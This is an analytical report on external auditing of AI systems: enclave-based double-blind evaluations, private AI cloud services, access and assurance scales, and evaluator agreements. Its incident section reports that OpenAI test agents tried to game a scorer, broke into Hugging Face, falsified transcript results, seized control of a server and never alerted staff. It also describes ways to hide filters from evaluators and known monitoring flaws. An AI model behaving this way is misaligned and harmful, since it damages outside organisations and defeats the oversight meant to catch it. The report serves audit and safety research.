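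The trial used records from a live service, and because the researchers never saw the data, they avoided a lengthy legal review. But Dailymotion chose which data to upload and could refuse any question. If it had left out the most suggestive videos, the code would still have run and produced a result more favorable to the company. The hospital's logs could be incomplete in the same way, and PySyft doesn't solve this problem.

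### The 2024 rehearsal

In 2024, OpenMined tried PySyft with an enclave, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public substitutes for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, for AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

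The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Each had a server holding its real material and a mock version. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and could check the attestation of the enclave that would run it and read a shared log of all project activity. After they approved, the enclave received the real model and questions, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

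Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. They spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the enclave to receive the files, run the code and return the result. Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours". Neither figure is much use for planning a real audit. The partners also wanted to know how long each organisation would take to approve the trial internally, but they published no figure for this. Internal approval would probably take far longer than a call.

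The trial left much unproved. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, although not its questions, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. With a larger model spread over many GPUs, the timing of messages between the chips might also reveal proprietary details. Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that researchers had solved the foundational problems and that mainly engineering remained. That seems premature, since *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* lists hiding the architecture and preventing timing leaks as problems that need research.

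### Approving code that neither side can fully read

Joint approval is easy when both sides can read all the code. But the code that runs a proprietary model may contain trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's scoring method. In their 2026 paper on double-blind evaluation, Trask and colleagues extend PySyft's procedure to cover this case. For F and A, it would work like this:

1. F or A rents an enclave and starts it. Whoever does so can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
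2. Both ask the enclave for its signed report and check which software it is running.
3. If F's code has to fit closely with A's, A supplies a mock version of the model and F develops its test on that. If A uses a standard interface, it can just tell F which one.
4. A uploads the weights and the code that runs them. F uploads its questions and its scoring code. Either may black out parts of its code.
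5. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code, along with signed confirmation that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose when submitting the code.

Step 5 relies on most of the code for running a model being calls to public libraries such as PyTorch. A's secret is how it combines these calls. Some library functions only do arithmetic in memory, such as adding two tables of numbers, and others open network connections. A can therefore hide a passage of code and let a tool called syft-restrict check that the passage calls only functions from an approved list. If nothing on the list can send data out, or write it somewhere that another program would send it from, the hidden passage can't pass F's questions to A. The same check lets F hide its scoring method.

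The list restricts where hidden code can send data, but not what it computes. Using only approved arithmetic functions, A could write a filter in the hidden passage that recognises questions about weapons and replaces the model's answers with polite refusals. F would then conclude that the model was very safe. The check therefore protects the confidentiality of F's questions better than the accuracy of F's conclusions. To rule out the filter, F would also need evidence that the hospital's service runs the same code and weights.

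The choice in step 6 also affects whether F's questions stay secret. If A receives detailed results, hidden code could encode some of the questions in them without opening a network connection. F can avoid this by keeping the results to itself or giving A only a total score.

### Gemini and the unused questions

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had tried the procedure with one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so this time both sides had something to protect.

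The first set of questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts across 12 hazard categories, plus reserve sets that can replace prompts that are no longer fresh. The trial used reserve prompts that no model had processed. These prompts were meant to elicit help with, for example, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime.

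The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out this evaluation. Its staff, who had helped define what counts as a harmful answer, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the model's answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation, using its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

| Component | Who supplied it | Who had to trust the supplier, and for what |
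| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's weights and the software that serves them | Google | The evaluators, to test the real model and not leak their prompts |
| AILuminate prompts | MLCommons | AVERI, to have kept them from every model developer |
| Judgement of the AILuminate answers | AVERI | Google and the public, to judge fairly |
| Singapore prompts | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Google and the public, to choose a fair test |
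| PySyft, which handled submission and approval | OpenMined | Both sides, to run only what they had approved |
| Processor with Intel's TDX enclave technology | Intel | Both sides, to isolate memory and guard its signing keys |
| H100 GPU in confidential mode | NVIDIA | Both sides, for the same reasons |
| Cloud machine, operating system and attestation service | Google | The evaluators, to report truthfully what was running |

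In the general design, the evaluator receives only overall scores, but AVERI's staff saw the individual answers. This improves the audit because a person can notice when a refusal contains half of the forbidden instructions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

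Trask and colleagues describe the set-up but give no scores, number of prompts or measured running time. They cite version 1.0 of the benchmark for the prompts and version 1.4 for the judging criteria, and don't explain the difference. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Gemini did well, and couldn't repeat the evaluation from the published description. The trial does show that security, legal and engineering staff at a large developer would agree to the arrangement, which nobody had shown before. Most of the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the trial's success, since 23 of the paper's 30 authors work for Google or OpenMined.

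Google DeepMind and OpenMined both call the model "frontier-class", which is also generous for a light version of Gemini that ran on a single GPU. Trask and colleagues next plan to use clusters of GPUs, with a method of hiding the model's architecture, a problem already listed as unsolved in 2024.

### How much the evaluators still trusted Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the code check was incomplete. They wanted to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, but replacing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected or limited to the approved list. They told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

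Because the system builds couldn't be reproduced and Google took part in checking the attestation, the evaluators depended on Google to run code they couldn't read on a machine that only Google could fully vouch for. Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is true if Google is honest. If Google had wanted to cheat, the uninspected code would have been an obvious place to hide a leak. Google's staff also have physical access to its servers, and researchers had already used such access to defeat Intel's attestation.

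The main risk may be accidental leakage rather than deliberate cheating. Prompts that an evaluator sends through a company's ordinary service can end up in a log, and someone may later include that log in training data without knowing what it contains. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. A promise not to keep logs helps only if everyone follows it. In the Gemini trial, the prompts never passed through the ordinary service, so they did not enter its logs. This seems a real improvement even if some of the code went unread, and it probably explains why AVERI could reasonably accept that gap.

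Unlike a benchmark owner, who needs to keep the questions secret, F needs evidence that the tested weights are the ones customers use. Secrecy doesn't provide that evidence, and Trask and colleagues describe no step that does. The signed answers in *Attestable Audits* would provide it.

Secret questions also don't prevent a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and published the one that scored best. If 27 equally good versions take a test, and random error in the scores has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest score will be about four points too high on average, even if nobody has seen the questions. F should therefore insist on reporting every version it tests, or at least the number tested.

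For the hospital's assistant, F could write invented patient files and run them through A's model in an enclave. A test of the model alone would miss faults in how E's harness shortens files or displays approvals, so E would also have to submit its code, perhaps with parts blacked out. The enclave shouldn't be able to send real email, so the test would need a mock mail gateway too. This would test the assistant much better than the benchmarks in these trials, but A, E, F and the hospital would have to review and approve one another's code. That review was the slow part of both trials, even with only two organisations involved.

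### Private AI services open to inspection

The enclaves in these trials existed only for a test, but some consumer services use protected machines for everyday requests. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In 2025, Meta introduced Private Processing for tasks such as summarising unread WhatsApp messages, and Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on its phones.

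Apple lets outsiders inspect the software behind its service. It records a measurement of each software release in a public log that it can't alter without detection. Before sending a request, a phone checks the server's attestation against the log, and it sends nothing if the server's software isn't listed. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can run it on a Mac and look for ways data could leak. It has released the source code of some security components and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

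Researchers can therefore examine the same software that handles people's requests. To add a component that stored everyone's questions, Apple would have to publish a release containing it or ship phones that skip the check. But researchers must study much of the software without its source code, which is slow and can miss things. They also have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple designs both the chips and the service. F at least has C and D, which are separate companies from B.

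Outside reviewers have found faults in such services that comparing software measurements would have missed. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system and found that it loaded some settings after measuring the software. Before Meta fixed this, an insider at the company could have used those settings to make the machine run extra code without changing the attestation.

Another security firm, NCC Group, reviewed Google's system, which uses a relay to hide who sent each request. It found that the timing of traffic through the relay could identify users in some circumstances. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the relay at once. NCC Group also found flaws in the attestation process that could have interrupted the service, and Google said it was working on them. Overall, NCC Group concluded that the design greatly limits who can see users' data, unless Google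 as an organisation decides to expose it.

All three services were built to keep users' data private, not to let an auditor judge the model. The two aims conflict over records. To protect privacy, Apple's servers delete each request after answering it and keep no general log of what people asked. F needs those records to sample answers, rerun requests or look for a pattern of mistakes. If a summary left out the message that mattered, F could confirm which software had run but would have nothing on the server to examine.

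The user's own device may still have the message and the summary. The hospital could likewise keep its doctors' requests and the assistant's answers on its own server, while B's machines keep no copy. F could tell that the hospital's copies of the answers were genuine if the enclave had signed each answer, as in *Attestable Audits*.

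## Incident investigations based on developers' records

If the hospital's assistant sends a scan to the wrong clinic, F can investigate using only the records that B, E and the hospital already kept, and depends on them to hand over the right ones. Outside investigators were in this position after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

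### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company used to work out a timeline and list the credentials the attacker touched. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them or who was running them.

OpenAI, by contrast, had transcripts of the agents' runs, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, but it didn't know that the agents had attacked anyone. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but at first nothing connected the activity to Hugging Face.

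The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded that its agents had likely carried out the attack. It announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

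This match is some of the best evidence in the case, because OpenAI had no control over what Hugging Face recorded. It is the same kind of check as comparing the harness's log with the mail gateway's.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice the problem in its own records. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an internal server as a message board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, they found that agents had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A copy of the same log held by F would have helped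 only if someone at F had read it in time and could have stopped the test.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to its premises. Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. After six days there, they published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

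OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they did. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. METR had proposed a broader inquiry in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to look for the cause in particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and accepted that this could take weeks or months.

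The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, which OpenAI selected and which grew over three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts supplied | How OpenAI selected them | Messages the investigators could trace to an agent in the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
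| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the intrusion | Not yet tested |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | As before | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, some of them already supplied, for about 1,300 in all | A search for every agent in the test that had used the main board | 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

The last column covers the part of the investigation most useful to other auditors. On the second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the researchers could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. Nothing in the transcripts showed this gap, since an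 intact log may still be incomplete.

On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. They conclude that the agents in their final set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is a fair best estimate, although one untraced message in 100 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 4.7% missing. Many transcripts had lost some of their content, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

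The test could reveal a poor selection of transcripts, but it was less able to catch a dishonest developer, because OpenAI also supplied the messages. If OpenAI had removed an agent from both the transcripts and the messages, the researchers would have had no message to trace. Investigators could run a stricter test by looking for a transcript behind each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log. Wijk and colleagues used Hugging Face's timeline for technical details of the attack, but they used the board to check whether the transcripts were complete.

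The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. They could interview staff and ask for more data, but OpenAI decided what to provide. When they asked for a broader set of data in early August, OpenAI said it would take too long, and they agreed to publish and describe the gaps. OpenAI supplied most of what they wanted only after the second test. If they had stopped at the two days first planned, they would have had less than a third of the relevant activity.

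OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but F would face the same pressure if its next job depended on B's goodwill.

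### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and begun looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer.

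Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks had no proper solution. Early reports had said that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for them.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

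These findings differ in strength. The number of messages comes from the board itself, and F could recount it. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement of each transcript. The finding about motive also depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted.

### Agents that changed their own records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain results that an agent falsified. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they reached an answer, so they developed ways to make an action appear to have a different result. In one test, an agent's command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

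All the falsified results the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler changes and found none, but acknowledged that a successful forgery could be invisible in the transcript. The search also missed some changes they knew about, so the true share is probably above 7%.

The investigators had a similar doubt about the message board. Agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from those last days, so they couldn't rule out that some had. If OpenAI had sent an outsider a hash of the board each night, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed older entries before OpenAI made the copy.

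### More text than people could read

The three researchers had six days on site, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 31 years to read them.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute to make this possible. The agents searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the 12 searches, the researchers didn't have time to go through much of the analysis.

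They tried to check the work by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning was often hard to understand without a lot of context. They report several errors:

- An agent that was preparing a draft chart left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified results, which became one of the main findings.
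- An agent described how one of the attackers had submitted harmful code under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem.

Small changes in the instructions could also greatly change the results. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. An auditor who reports such a percentage should publish the criteria with it.

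GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Using a model to investigate an attack it took part in gets the lowest grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for what the auditor's AI shares with the audited system.

Hugging Face avoided that problem partly by accident. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. This is good advice for F too, since patient files would raise the same confidentiality problem. But a different model can also make mistakes,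 and Hugging Face doesn't report an error rate for its analysis.

The computing credits alone cost about $300 per transcript. The hospital's assistant would produce far shorter records, so F could have people read a random sample to estimate how often the AI reader is wrong. Wijk and colleagues checked one part of their work this way. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, though a separate test found one that was off by about nine hours.

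### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The two reports agree on which models took part, when the attack happened, and that the message board existed. They also agree that the agents showed no interest in deceiving people, only automated graders, and that impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

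The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely largely on OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when writing its own report. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

The reports also differ in places:

- **Motive.** OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on learning about the scorer.
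- **Altered logs.** OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use other logs, but neither report explains this.
- **Stolen credentials.** At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI counts 14 and Wijk and colleagues count two. Hugging Face could probably settle this from its own records.
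- **The start of the message board.** OpenAI dates the first message after it rebuilt the server to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They also write that the agent behind it had begun making test entries seven hours earlier, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message.

Much of OpenAI's report has no outside confirmation in either document:

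| Statement by OpenAI | Evidence from anyone else |
| --- | --- |
| Its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's own log |
| A cloud company's platform, on which the agents took over a customer's application, remained secure | Confirmation from the cloud company, Modal |
| Most of the activity came from one internal research model | Wijk and colleagues, using OpenAI's transcripts |
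| Agents had used improvised message boards since May | Interviews with OpenAI's staff |
| On 27 June, staff saw no need to stop the test | None |
| The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data | None specified |
| Monitoring that OpenAI has since installed would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | None |

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate "key findings", but doesn't say which ones. Unlike the others, the last statement in the table is a prediction about what would have happened, so even perfect logs wouldn't prove it. An outsider could test it by running the new monitor on the old transcripts, mixed with harmless ones to count false alarms.

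### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

METR also investigated incidents in Anthropic's tests in 2026. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. If those organisations kept logs, investigators could use them to check whether Anthropic's list of the models' actions was complete, as with Hugging Face. But a victim's log doesn't contain the test's instructions or settings. Investigators would need to get these from whoever ran the test to find out whether a model had reason to think its targets were simulated.

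The Australian case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It mainly raises a question about delay, because the access took place in June 2026 but OpenAI became aware of it only in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. A complete log kept by the government could show what left the portal in June, so nobody would have to rely on OpenAI's reconstruction months later. It might not show who was responsible, since Hugging Face had a detailed log and still couldn't identify OpenAI's agents.

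### What a separate log would have settled

The judgements below are inferences from single cases. They assume a log that covered all the relevant traffic and that neither the developer nor its agents could alter.

| Case | A separate log would probably settle | It would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | When each action happened, which results the agents falsified, and whether the investigators had every agent's transcript | Why the agents joined in, what training contributed, and why staff let testing resume |
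| Anthropic's tests | Which actions reached the three organisations, and when | Whether the models took their targets for real ones |
| Medicare portal | What the portal released in June | Why OpenAI noticed only in August, and whether it should have reported sooner |

The log's location matters as much as its ownership. In the Hugging Face case, agents gained control of the server that carried their messages, so they could have accessed a recorder on that server. They also exchanged some files through outside services, which such a recorder would have missed. A recorder at the edge of the test network, on machines that the agents couldn't reach, would have had a better chance of capturing both the messages and the file exchanges.

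Investigators need a different record to establish what a company knew and when. If OpenAI had sent an outsider a daily hash of its security alerts and its staff's decisions about them, an investigator could now confirm that nobody had later rewritten the entry for 27 June or backdated one to August. The hospital could ask B for the same arrangement at almost no cost. The hashes would show when B's staff wrote down a warning, but F would still have to judge whether the staff should have understood it.

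## The access auditors get: levels, contracts and laws

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. Most outside evaluators depend on similar agreements, which each developer negotiates separately. Two papers from January 2026 offer scales for comparing these agreements, one for what an evaluator may see and do, and the other for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

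### What an evaluator may see and do

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Their three Access Levels combine these aspects, and each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
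| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, "black-box" | Query several versions, including one without safety training; read the written reasoning; switch off safety filters | The system prompt, risky topics in the training data, the safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data; control the sampling; see the probability of each token | How its tools are configured, and the detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
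| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change activations; choose the objective for further training; examine the safety filters directly | The make-up of the training data, full reports of internal tests, and the design of the agent software | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives F more than a paying customer gets, because customers can't switch off the filters or query a version without safety training.

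The scale is meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that involves. It recognises three standards (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods), and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each. In their reading, AL1 is the least a signatory must provide, and AL2 is already within reach of frontier developers. They acknowledge that the Code is open to other interpretations and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

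Calling AL1 best practice overstates how much time auditors currently get. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. Their paper describes AL1 as leaving evaluators too little time to repeat tests and AL2 as giving them longer, but the minimum time is the same for both. F should therefore negotiate the number of days separately from the access level.

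More time has a drawback too, because A may change the model while F is testing it. F could end up with a thorough report on a version that A never released.

### How much confidence an audit supports

The second scale comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 paper that brought together audits, logs and secure chips. The new paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with costs that it calls loose estimates:

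| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test one system, read selected documents and interview key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
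| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system or decision, with access to all models' internals and to internal messages about safety | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Use hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in cryptography |

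Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and expected it to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic because that level relies on hardware attestation, which researchers with physical access to servers have already defeated.

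Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers, helped write the paper. They know what these assessments involve, but their employers would gain work if more developers commissioned audits.

An audit can score high on one scale and low on the other. Suppose A gives F everything on the AL3 list for five weeks. If F spends that time on one model and takes A's word for which version customers use, the audit may still reach only AAL-1. AAL-2 is the first level that addresses the hospital's identity claim, through statistical signatures similar to the fingerprint tests that IRIS and Bruckner use.

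Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor might correctly approve a developer's best-known product but miss a riskier internal model, or approve a configuration that the developer changes a week later. Continuous monitoring at the higher levels is meant to detect such changes.

This wouldn't be enough for the hospital, because its system is spread across several companies. An AAL-4 audit of A could find every model that A has hidden and still miss a change in how E's harness shortens patient files. F would also need the same kind of access to E and B.

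### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for such access on the grounds that tests of a finished model come too late. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test just before release could have caught it.

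OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail:

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Question | Whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's tests after training would reveal faults such as deception |
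| Material | Relevant code and training data, training records with the model's reasoning, and earlier versions of models | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| OpenAI staff available | People whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available to provide context |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
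| Publication | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect the conclusions | One report under Transluce's editorial control, but with no results from internal-only models |

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

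The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious limit. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it couldn't tell the public. It would give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. The hospital wouldn't learn of the problem unless OpenAI later released the model or chose to disclose it.

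Apollo's terms restrict how it can use what OpenAI employees tell it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that colleagues repeated a safety test until the model passed. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and the test records don't show it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, without revealing what the engineer said.

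OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data just because it was unfavourable. The promise is useful, but Apollo may struggle to tell when OpenAI has broken it, since a company could describe almost any embarrassing record as a security risk.

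METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. METR can sample versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and can decide what to look for within the agreed scope. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under negotiation in November.

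Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing. Its researchers will use its tools to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor who has helped repair a model is badly placed to certify it.

On the assurance scale, Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 in its length and material. But AAL-2 also calls for records of company decisions and interviews with staff in security, policy and product teams, and the pilot covers particular claims, models and periods that OpenAI and Apollo agreed on. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1 better. That is longer than the 20 business days in the EU Code, unless holidays take up much of the time.

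### How the terms have changed

OpenAI's agreements look more open than two earlier exercises. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its system for monitoring agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices stayed in the building (Reuters, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, The Straits Times). They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible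 way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass their security limits.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had redacted anything. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

The right to disclose redactions is the clearest improvement in the November terms, because without it readers may assume that a short report describes everything the assessors found. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of its agreement. This right poses little risk to OpenAI's confidentiality, because Apollo can say that evidence is missing without revealing it.

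### Payment and other business

An assessor with good access may still have reasons to go easy on the company it assesses. For the pilot, OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work, but Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access, which it can do only if OpenAI agrees.

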